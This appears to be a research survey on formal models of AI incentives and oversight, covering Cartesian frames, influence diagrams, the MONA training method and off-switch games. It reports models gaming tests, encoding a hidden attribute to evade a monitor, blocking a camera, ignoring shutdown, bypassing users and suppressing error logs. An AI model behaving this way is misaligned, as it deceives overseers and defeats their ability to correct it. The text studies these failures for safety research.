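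An agent can see the weather perfectly and still not observe rain by Garrabrant's definition, if someone responds to the agent's plan. Suppose a friend can tell what the agent would do in rain, and on sunny days brings ice cream only if the agent would have carried an umbrella in rain. To observe rain, the agent would need an option that gives the same result as "always carry" when it rains and "never carry" when it is sunny. On a sunny day, that option would have to lead to no umbrella and no ice cream. But the friend brings ice cream to any agent that would carry an umbrella in rain, so no such option exists. An agent that decides only after seeing rain will ignore the ice cream, while one that plans in advance can take it into account.

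### What frames leave out

A frame contains no probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a good source of information from a poor one. Suppose the umbrella agent sees only a forecast, which may be wrong. There are now four columns, one for each combination of weather and forecast. The agent has four options: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, follow the forecast, or do the opposite of what the forecast suggests. If the forecast is part of each world, the agent observes the forecast. But it does not observe rain, because none of its options is to carry the umbrella in exactly the two rainy columns.

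The table is the same whether a forecast is right 99% of the time or is no better than a coin toss. In the earlier guessing game, a glimpse of the coin, correct 80% of the time, raised the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8. A frame alone cannot express this gain. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) lists adding probabilities over environments as future work. Without them, the framework cannot represent an agent as maximising expected utility.

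What an agent observes also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which heats the computer, and then say either that answer or the opposite. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, which keeps the computer cool, or give either of these fixed answers while wasting enough energy to heat the computer.

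If the worlds record only whether the number is prime and whether the answer is right, these six strategies reduce to four different rows. The rows cover every combination of right and wrong answers for prime and non-prime numbers, so the AI observes whether the number is prime. If the worlds also record heat, the AI does not observe this, because it has no option that carries out the policy "say 'prime' without thinking if the number is prime, otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking". Such an option would have to give the right answer every time and leave the computer cool.

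As long as the simpler description can still express an event, leaving out detail can thus make an unobservable event observable, but not the reverse. It doesn't change the agent's control over the event. The simpler description may be adequate for someone who cares only about the answers, but not for someone who monitors the computer's temperature or pays for its electricity.

The most serious practical limitation is that the modeller must know the agent's options before inferring what it observes. Analysts often want to find out whether a system can respond to some fact in the first place. A trained neural network with fixed parameters has only one strategy, so a frame built from that strategy alone would make every event observable. Shah suggests treating the possible parameter settings as the options. The network would then observe its inputs, because different settings let its outputs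 depend on them in arbitrary ways.

Real networks are too small for this to hold exactly. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^(32,000,000) settings, fewer than the 2^(33,554,432) ways to answer yes or no to every possible 25-bit input. If one setting answers yes to every input and another answers no to every input, the network fails to observe at least one of the 25 bits in Garrabrant's sense. It might still use every bit in the tasks that matter. Shah warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network, and says the framework cannot apply directly to deterministic physical laws because it assumes that agents choose freely.

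### Corrections and later work

Readers found at least one mistake in the original series of posts. Garrabrant had claimed that an agent that can choose which of two games to play controls only the events it could control in one of them. Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample in which the agent can only ensure an event in one game and only prevent it in the other, so it controls the event by choosing the game. Garrabrant withdrew the claim, and this did not affect the theorem about control and observation.

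Later work covers other parts of the framework. The 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues focuses on levels of description and on how several agents, such as the departments of a company, can combine into one. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to many agents and adds "manageability", an agent's ability to bring about an event with a given level of certainty if the others behave in particular ways. This relaxes the all-or-nothing definition of control, but not the one for observation.

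Garrabrant moved on to finite factored sets, a framework for describing how things depend on one another without assuming agents or beliefs. The AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces it with the example of a chess player whose move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, which in turn depends on the player's move. *Factored space models* (2024) cites this framework and studies causality between levels of description.

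## Influence diagrams: how information links change incentive verdicts

An influence diagram is more compact than a Cartesian frame, which requires a list of everything the agent could do, or a game tree, which requires a branch for every possible course of events. It is a graph with one node for each variable and arrows that show direct dependence. Chance nodes represent facts the agent does not choose, decision nodes represent its choices, and utility nodes represent what it is trying to maximise. The arrows cannot form a loop. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows represent cause and effect, so the modeller can also work out what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside.

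Decision analysts originally used these diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them instead to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training makes it good at maximising a given objective. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school, and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction:

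race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

Two further arrows run into the predicted grade, which is the decision. One comes from high school and the other from gender.

An arrow into a decision is an information link. The arrow from high school to the predicted grade means only that the predictor has this information when it decides and may use it. The modeller leaves open how the predictor uses it, which is the predictor's strategy. Other arrows represent effects that a complete model has to specify, such as the effect of education on grades. Omitting an information link is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out strategies. Without an arrow from race to the predicted grade, no strategy in the model can use race directly.

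### Memory that nobody drew

When an agent makes several decisions, the modeller must also specify what the agent remembers. Older work often assumed "no forgetting", which gives the agent perfect recall whether or not the diagram has arrows for it. In a limited-memory influence diagram, the agent remembers only what the arrows show. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) adopts this convention because it can describe both agents that remember and agents that do not.

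The same diagram can therefore describe two different agents. Suppose the agent that sees a coin in the morning and must name the face in the evening also puts a red or blue sticker on its desk in the morning, which has no effect on the payoff. The diagram has an information link from the coin to the morning decision and none into the evening decision. If we read it as a limited-memory diagram, the agent forgets the coin and can earn only 1/2, whereas if we assume no forgetting, the agent remembers the coin and earns 1.

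The arrows into the evening decision also determine whether the agent gains from looking at the coin in the morning. The value of information of a variable X for a decision D is

(best expected utility with the arrow X → D) − (best expected utility without it).

An observation with a positive value is "material". For the morning decision, the value of seeing the coin is as follows:

| What the evening decision can depend on | Best expected utility | Value of seeing the coin in the morning |
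|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 |
| The sticker | 1 | 1/2 |
| The sticker and the coin | 1 | 0 |

If the agent can see the sticker in the evening, it can use red for heads and blue for tails, so the morning observation is worth 1/2. Without the memory arrow from the sticker to the evening decision, the observation is worth nothing. Apart from the sticker, the example comes from *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024), which uses it to show that remembering a past decision can be valuable.

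The last row shows the effect of the arrow that the no-forgetting assumption adds implicitly. The morning observation is worthless there because the evening decision has its own arrow from the coin, which remains when the modeller deletes the morning one. If the agent could know the coin in the evening only by remembering it from the morning, losing the morning observation would again lower its expected utility by 1/2. So to determine whether an agent has a reason to open a confidential file, an analyst has to check what the agent will be able to read at later stages, including things that seem unrelated to the file.

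### Reading incentives from the graph

These calculations used exact probabilities and payoffs, which analysts of real systems rarely have. Graphical criteria require only the diagram's arrows and rely on d-separation, a test of whether two variables must be independent once certain others are known.

The test covers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A known variable B blocks a path that runs through it as a chain, A → B → C, or as a common cause, A ← B → C. In the university's diagram, anyone who knows the applicant's school learns nothing more about the grade from the applicant's race. A common effect, A → B ← C, blocks the path unless B, or something B affects, is known. For example, two separate coin tosses are independent, but someone who learns that the coins match can infer one from the other. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated,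 and they are independent given what is known, whatever the probabilities are.

Everitt and colleagues give criteria for three kinds of incentive in diagrams with a single decision:

| Incentive | Meaning | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information for X | The agent could do better if its decision could depend on X | With an arrow from X to the decision, an unblocked path from X to a utility the decision affects, given the decision and its other observations |
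| Response incentive on X | Under every optimal strategy, some change in X would change the decision | A directed path from X to the decision, after deleting information links that fail the test above |
| Instrumental control incentive on X | The agent can gain utility through its influence on X | A directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

The first criterion applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since an arrow back from a consequence would create a loop.

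All three criteria are sound and complete. If a graph fails a criterion, no choice of probabilities and payoffs can produce the corresponding incentive. If it passes, at least one choice produces the incentive, but others may not.

In the university's diagram, observing gender would not help the predictor, because nothing connects gender to the grade once the school and the prediction are known. Observing race would not help either, since the school already carries all the relevant information. But there is a possible response incentive on race, because race affects the school and the school affects the prediction. If the university removes the school from the predictor's inputs, both verdicts on race reverse. Knowing race could now improve accuracy, but the predictions cannot respond to race, because none of the predictor's inputs depends on it. An auditor who checked only the value of information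 would therefore flag the second design and miss the possible response incentive in the first.

Whether a response incentive is good or bad depends on the variable. A response incentive on race means that every optimal predictor would sometimes give a different prediction if the applicant's race were different. But a designer may want a response incentive on a shutdown button. Carey and colleagues point out that if an overseer's instruction cannot reach the agent through any material observation, some optimal strategy ignores the instruction.

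An instrumental control incentive concerns the variables an agent can influence. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Suppose political posts get clicks 60% of the time and other posts 40%. If a user saw political posts but had the opinions that the other posts would have produced, the rate would be 45%. Then 15 of the 20 percentage points gained come from changing the user's opinions. The formal definition uses the same kind of comparison, checking whether expected utility changes when the decision stays fixed but a variable X takes the value that another decision would have produced.

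One remedy is to reward the system for the clicks it would get from a model of the user's original opinions. This removes the path from posts through changed opinions to utility, and therefore the control incentive. The posts may still polarise people as a side effect, so Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a broader "impact incentive", which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence helps the agent. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists value of control, which is what an agent would gain if it could set a variable. A farmer could have value of control over the rain, but has no instrumental control incentive because nothing the farmer does affects it.

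### Several decisions

Most AI agents make many decisions, so the criteria for single decisions do not directly apply to them. Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the value-of-information criterion to diagrams with sufficient recall, which they also call solubility. In such a diagram, the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier.

To test for this, the modeller gives each decision Dᵢ an extra parent Πᵢ, which represents the rule the agent uses there. The diagram has sufficient recall if there is an ordering of the decisions such that, for every i,

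the rule nodes of earlier decisions are d-separated from the utilities that Dᵢ affects, given Dᵢ and its observations.

The no-forgetting condition guarantees sufficient recall, but an agent can have sufficient recall and still forget a great deal. For example, an agent that sees only the current state in a Markov decision process has sufficient recall, because once it knows that state, knowing its past decision rules would not help it predict future rewards.

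For several decisions, the criterion is a procedure that deletes any information link whose variable is d-separated from the utilities the decision affects, given the decision and its other observations. One deletion can make another link useless, so the procedure retests the remaining links until it can delete no more. The order of deletion does not affect the result. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proved in 2000 that every deleted link has zero value. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved conversely that any remaining link from a chance node has positive value for some choice of probabilities and payoffs.

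The converse is hard to prove because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose a coin toss selects a target box, A or B, and the agent earns 1 if its final answer names the target. If the agent sees the target before its final answer, it gains nothing from also seeing it earlier. The proof therefore needs a payoff that makes the final answer depend on the earlier choice. For example, suppose each box contains a random bit. The agent first chooses which box to open, then sees the target and the opened box's bit, and finally names a box and states its bit. It earns 1 for naming the target and 1 for stating that box's bit correctly.

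An agent that sees the target before opening a box always earns 2. Without that observation, it opens the wrong box half the time. When it does, its best option is to name the target anyway and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average. It therefore earns 1.75 on average overall, so the early observation is worth 0.25.

The converse does not cover links from earlier decisions. If an agent must make the same choice twice, its memory of the first choice passes the graphical test but has no value, since the agent can decide both choices in advance.

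Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their result to a model in which a person suggests an action to an AI system at each step and the system decides what to do. The person knows something about the reward that the system does not. The criterion confirms that the suggestions can be valuable to the system, as earlier researchers had claimed, whatever the exact probabilities are.

### When a decision carries a message

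The agent with the visible sticker lacks sufficient recall. In the evening, the best response to a red sticker depends on whether the agent's morning rule used red for heads or for tails. The agent is signalling to itself. If it can also see the coin in the evening, it no longer needs to interpret the sticker, and the diagram has sufficient recall again.

Without sufficient recall, an information link that fails the graphical test still has no value, but nobody has proved that every link that passes can be valuable. Proving this requires constructing a problem in which the agent cannot do as well without the observation. This is difficult because the agent can often make up for the missing observation by passing messages between decisions.

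Carey and colleagues show how an observation meant to be essential can turn out to be useless. An agent has to state a hidden bit U. Z is a random bit, and W is a bit that equals 1 exactly when U and Z differ, so Z and W together reveal U but neither does alone. The agent observes Z and W when it makes an early decision, but only Z and that early decision when it makes the final one. The researcher intends the agent to use the early decision to pass on W, which would make Z essential at the end. But the agent can instead work out U early and pass that on, so it no longer needs Z at the end. The fix is to change the problem so that the final answer requires more information than the early decision can carry.

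Using constructions of this kind, they proved a partial result in 2024. Every observation in a diagram, including the memory of an earlier decision, can be material if three conditions hold:

- Every decision affects the outcome.
- Every observation remains connected to the outcome, given the decision it informs and that decision's other observations.
- For every information link, the rule for the decision it informs remains connected to the outcome even given the agent's other observations and decisions, and any further decisions that these determine.

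The theorem covers the sticker diagram. For diagrams it doesn't cover, the best available test, published by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim in 2020, identifies more useless links than the simple procedure does. It is not yet known whether the test identifies all of them. One obstacle is that an agent can split a message between two intermediate decisions. Each can carry a scrambled version of a bit, which the final decision recovers by comparing them, and blocking one channel is then not enough.

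I think an unresolved link should count as potentially valuable in a safety analysis, because an agent that seems to have no use for a piece of information may be able to pass it to a later stage that can use it.

### Several agents, and nodes for their rules

A multi-agent influence diagram gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a worker, either hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to go to university. A company's hiring algorithm observes whether the worker has a degree but not the worker's temperament. A game tree represents the algorithm's decision with four nodes in two information sets, while the diagram uses one decision node, with an arrow from the degree and none from temperament. A diagram never has to be larger than the equivalent tree, though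 a tree can be clearer when some decisions arise only on some paths.

A mechanised graph adds a node for the rule behind each decision, and nodes for the probabilities and payoffs behind the other variables. An arrow from the worker's rule to the algorithm's rule means that the algorithm's best rule may depend on the worker's. The hiring example has arrows in both directions, because whether a degree is worth the effort depends on how the algorithm treats degrees, and how the algorithm should treat them depends on who gets one. A single agent's rules can form the same kind of loop. An agent has sufficient recall exactly when the arrows among its own rule nodes contain no loop. The agent with the sticker lacks sufficient recall because its morning and evening rules depend on each other.

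Rule nodes also distinguish forgetfulness from absent-mindedness. Fox and colleagues compare a forgetful Bob, who submits a move and later confirms it, with an absent-minded Bob, who may turn over a coin that starts heads up. If the coin still shows heads, the absent-minded Bob can't tell whether he has already had his turn. Ordinary diagrams can't distinguish the two cases because both appear as two decisions with no arrow between them. In the mechanised graph, the forgetful Bob has a separate rule node for each decision, while the absent-minded Bob has one rule node with arrows to both, each representing a separate random draw from the same rule. Likewise, an AI system that restarts with identical inputs needs one rule node, while a system that works in two sessions with different instructions needs two.

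### MONA: removing a path from the diagram

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the criterion for instrumental control incentives to design a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to a high total reward, including rewards at later steps. An agent can therefore learn to do something at one step that lets it collect an undeserved reward at another, a problem they call multi-step reward hacking. Their alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action aᵢ only on

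rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ,

where rᴵᵢ is the immediate reward and rᴬᵢ is an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on.

Their theorem states that, when choosing aᵢ, a MONA agent has a control incentive on the immediate state and the two rewards above, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one on all of them. The proof traces directed paths. In ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to a later reward, and all those rewards count as utility. Under MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for this action, so no such path exists. Strictly, the criterion shows only that the ordinary agent may have these incentives, since its actions might make no difference to later rewards in a particular environment. Under MONA, the incentives on later states and rewards are absent whatever the probabilities.

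The result depends on what the overseer knows when giving approval. If approval depends on the action's actual outcome, a path again runs from the action through later states to a reward the agent is trained on, and the incentive can return. The agent also keeps an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA does not prevent bad actions that earn a high reward in a single step.

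Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In two of them the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. One of these two was a programming task in which the model wrote tests and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the code easy to write. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

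The other language task closely resembles the example of the coin and the sticker. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to evade the monitor by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. Its score rose above the maximum possible without using nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on its performance.

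The researchers then tested the assumption about approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each rewritten text and using the result as the approval score. The hidden use of nationality came back, even though training was still limited to one step. The model had learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes and a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in, so an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box. Agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

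These demonstrations are small, and the two language tasks have only two steps each. They fit the theorem well, especially the experiment in which approval depended on a simulated outcome. But the theorem is about what training rewards, and a model may pursue a reward hack for other reasons or find one by accident.

Even perfectly accurate approval is not necessarily safe. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under the best strategy, MONA finds a strategy that is optimal for the original reward. If that reward has a flaw, the strategy may exploit it, just as a strategy from ordinary training would. The agent would still have no control incentive on later states, because the approval would depend on a forecast and not on what happened. The protection comes from an overseer who approves only steps that make sense to them, and it can weaken if they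 rely on a better predictor for the forecast. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, forecast a high reward and lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why. But if the overseer approves only what they understand, the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for later ones whose plans people could no longer evaluate reliably.

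## The off-switch and the overseer who sees only part of the situation

An off switch protects people only if the AI leaves it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard model of when an AI has a reason to do so. In the model, an AI can take an action worth U to a human, and switching the AI off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the AI has only probabilities for it. The AI wants whatever is best for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide.

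Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who is asked will allow the action exactly when it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, the AI's incentive to ask is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reason is the same as for the value of information. The human's answer tells the AI whether U is positive, and free information can't hurt a single decision maker who uses it well.

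The result depends on the link between U and the human's answer. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, asking would be worth only 1 in the example, and the AI would do better to act. A modeller who treats the human as an ordinary random part of the environment therefore removes the incentive to ask.

The AI has less incentive to ask a human who makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the AI were 95% sure that the action was good, the limit would fall to 0.05, and if it were certain, any chance of a mistake would be a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Making the AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants does not solve the problem, because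 the AI then asks when it should act. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues describe the requirement as a fine balance in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

The model also assumes that the human knows U, the full value of the action, so nothing the AI has seen could change the human's mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the two may have different information, but in the case they describe, the human has a key fact that the AI lacks. An AI that has read a large codebase or searched thousands of documents is more likely to have key facts that the human lacks.

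### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI each receive an observation that may reveal only part of the state. The AI then acts, switches itself off or asks the human to decide. Both still receive the same payoff, so they form a team, and the human is still rational.

Their main example involves a user who wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI has obtained code that works on only one of them, "legacy" code for 1.0 or "modern" code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The user knows the version and the AI knows the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

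| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

The worst case is modern code on version 1.0, which crashes the computer. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the AI always asks. The user must decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user should refuse, and on version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the user should agree. The code then runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

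To find the best pair of strategies, we can go through the user's four possible rules and work out the AI's best reply to each:

| When asked, the user agrees | AI's best reply | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Run legacy code; nothing is gained from modern code | 1/2 |
| Never | Run legacy code; nothing is gained from modern code | 1/2 |
| Only on version 1.0 | Ask about legacy code, discard modern code | 3/4 |
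| Only on version 2.0 | Run legacy code without asking, ask about modern code | 7/4 |

In the best pair, the AI runs legacy code without giving the user a chance to stop it, for a total payoff of 3 − 1 = 2 across the two versions. Asking would give −1, because the user would refuse on version 1.0, where the code works, and agree on version 2.0, where it fails. With modern code the AI asks, and the user's answer prevents the crash. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

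If the user and the AI could pool their information, they would run the code only when it suited the version and earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The actual user cannot see the code, and so cannot follow the rule "agree if the code suits the version". A modeller who assumed, as in the original game, that the user knows everything the AI knows would therefore be wrong both to calculate a payoff of 2 and to conclude that the AI can always ask.

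Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything the user cares about. If the payoffs leave something out, an AI that acts alone only when this maximises them could still bypass the user when the user would have had good reason to object.

### What being asked reveals

Asking is a form of signalling, because a user who knows the AI's rule can learn something from being asked. In the best pair above, the AI asks only about modern code, so the user can infer from the question that the code is modern. In this game the user would give the same answers without making that inference, but in others asking is valuable only if the user makes it.

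Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the human operator can't see this. Given the operator's preferences, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and there is a 30% chance that it is not. The grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, so an operator who learns nothing from being asked will let the robot go ahead. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects this response will not ask, even when it knows that the shelf is about to collapse.

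The problem disappears if the operator and the robot both understand a question to mean "the shelf is unsafe", because the operator will then stop the robot. The robot in the example gives only probability 0.5 to the operator having the preferences above, but asking whenever the shelf is unsafe still improves the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking. The two cases differ only in whether the operator and the robot share this convention, and what each of them observes stays the same. Tong finds that even without a convention at the start, the operator can become more willing to intervene over repeated rounds by seeing how earlier proposals turned out or by noticing when the robot asked.

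### When better information leads to fewer questions

The right amount of asking is clear in two cases. Garber and colleagues call the AI's observations redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the human's observations reveal. The AI can then always ask without loss, even if the human is far from knowing everything. The original game is a special case of this. If the human's observations are redundant instead, the AI can do equally well without ever asking.

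Full communication has the same effect. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that could tell the user the type of code could always ask, and the pair would earn 2. If the user could tell the AI the version, the pair would also earn 2, but the AI would never need to ask.

This suggests that an AI should ask more often as the human learns more or the AI learns less, but Garber and colleagues show that between the two extremes this can fail. In a variant of the game, the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

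| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of the version, so they can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Running the code in those cases is worth −3/4 on average, so the user refuses. The user agrees if the version is 2.0. The AI's best policy is to ask about both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

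If the user can instead see the full version number, the best rule is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0, which gains the +3 for type B code on version 1.1 and still avoids the −5. But this rule is bad for type A code, which is worth +1 on 1.0 and −2 on 1.1. The AI therefore runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3, and the AI asks half as often.

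Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant can see whether a program has few, some or many bugs, and asks the programmer in the first two cases. If it can no longer distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few bugs, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Limited communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues describe an AI with three possible observations. If it cannot send messages, it always asks. If it can attach one of two messages to a question, one best strategy is to ask after two of the observations, sending a different message for each, and to act without asking after the third. With three messages, it can report every observation and go back to always asking. Always asking does equally well in the two-message example, but a small increase in one of the payoffs makes asking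 less often the better strategy.

If the two parties coordinate on the best strategies, giving either one more information never lowers their joint payoff. It can, however, lead the AI to consult the human more or less often, so the number of questions is a poor measure of whether oversight has improved. If a developer gives users a better view of the system and it then consults them less, the developer cannot tell from this alone whether something has gone wrong.

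### What the model assumes

Garber and colleagues assume that the human and the AI have the same payoffs, that asking doesn't reduce those payoffs, that the game lasts one round and that both know its structure. Most of these assumptions come from the original off-switch game, and critics had already shown how much its results depend on them.

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine whether the original result makes an AI "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. If the AI proposes the −1 action and the human tells it to shut down, the AI learns that this action is bad.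 But it can do better by staying on and proposing the +1 action in the remaining 99 rounds, so it ignores the instruction. The AI loses this incentive if the human can also answer "wait", because an instruction to shut down then means that no other action is worth trying.

They also point out that answering questions takes time and effort. In the example at the start of this section, asking was worth 4 more than acting, so an AI that shares the human's payoffs would stop asking if each question lowered those payoffs by more than 4. People wouldn't want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug. Freedman and Gleave nevertheless find the failures in their examples fairly mild. The AI usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to take the action the human has just rejected.

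The assumption of common payoffs is more troubling. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, perhaps in the AI's initial beliefs or in its reward function. An AI that is confidently wrong about what people want will see little reason to consult them. Carey would prefer a small, verified module that obeys shutdown commands and that the system has no incentive to remove, even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. If the AI had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

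Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five separate objectives in a strict order of priority, with deference above success at the task. He proves that this produces corrigible behaviour in the partially observable game. The effect on the expected payoff depends on what the AI can communicate. In the File Deletion Game, the payoff would fall from 7/4 to 1 if the AI always asked but could say nothing else, and rise to 2 if it also truthfully reported the type of code.

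Other work changes the players or what they know about each other. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes that the human and the AI start from the same known probabilities, but acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AIs still defer when there are several of them. If each AI expects the others to act without consulting anyone, waiting for an answer can leave it worse off, and AIs that would defer if alone may all act at once.

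### Feedback from people who cannot see everything

Hidden information also affects how people train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If the raters see only part of what happened, they reward what looks good to them. Garber and colleagues cite 2024 work by Leon Lang and others showing that such training can lead a model to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

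A simple case shows why suspicion alone does not solve the problem. Suppose a model's code fails half the time, and the model can either leave the error messages in the log or suppress them. A rater who sees only the log gives 0 if it contains errors and a positive rating r if it is clean. The model earns r/2 on average if it leaves the messages in place and r if it suppresses them. The rater may learn to distrust clean logs and lower r, but suppressing the errors still earns twice as much. To change this, the rater must be able to see whether the model suppressed anything.

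A related problem can arise even when the AI has the right goal. Garber and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others on assistance games, in which the AI aims to maximise the human's payoff but may not know exactly what the human wants. The off-switch game is one example. Emmons and colleagues showed that when the human sees only part of the situation, the AI's best strategy can include interfering with what the human observes. Such behaviour therefore doesn't require a training method that rewards ratings instead of the user's real interests.

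An example from Garber and colleagues helps explain this. An action is worth +1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2 it is worth +2 or −3, depending on a detail that only the AI sees. The three situations are equally likely, as are the two values of the detail. The human judges the action by their own observations and does not consider why the AI asked.

If the human can tell all three situations apart, they approve the action only in situation 1, because in situation 2 it is worth −1/2 on average, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If the human can tell only whether it is situation 3, they approve in the other two, where the action is worth 1/4 on average. The AI can then ask when the detail is favourable and switch itself off when it is not, which raises the expected payoff to 1/2. An AI that could choose what this human sees would therefore choose the less informative view,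 for the human's benefit. A human who understood that the AI asks only when the detail is favourable could also get 1/2 with the better view, so in this example the AI has an incentive to hide information only because the human learns nothing from the AI's decision to ask.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The obvious remedy for hidden information is to ask the AI what it knows. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of training an AI to answer such questions honestly even when nobody can check the answers. They called it eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to state the problem precisely and prove a limit on what feedback can achieve.

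A variable is latent for the developers if they do not observe it. Their feedback cannot depend directly on a latent variable, so the diagram has no arrow from it to the training reward. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Honest and truthful answers are the same for an AI that has enough information to identify the right answer and a sufficiently accurate model of the world, so rewarding true answers might seem a good way to train honesty.

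But developers can reward only the answers that an evaluator believes to be true. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels. Training could produce an honest agent, which reports its own best judgement, or an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer would say.

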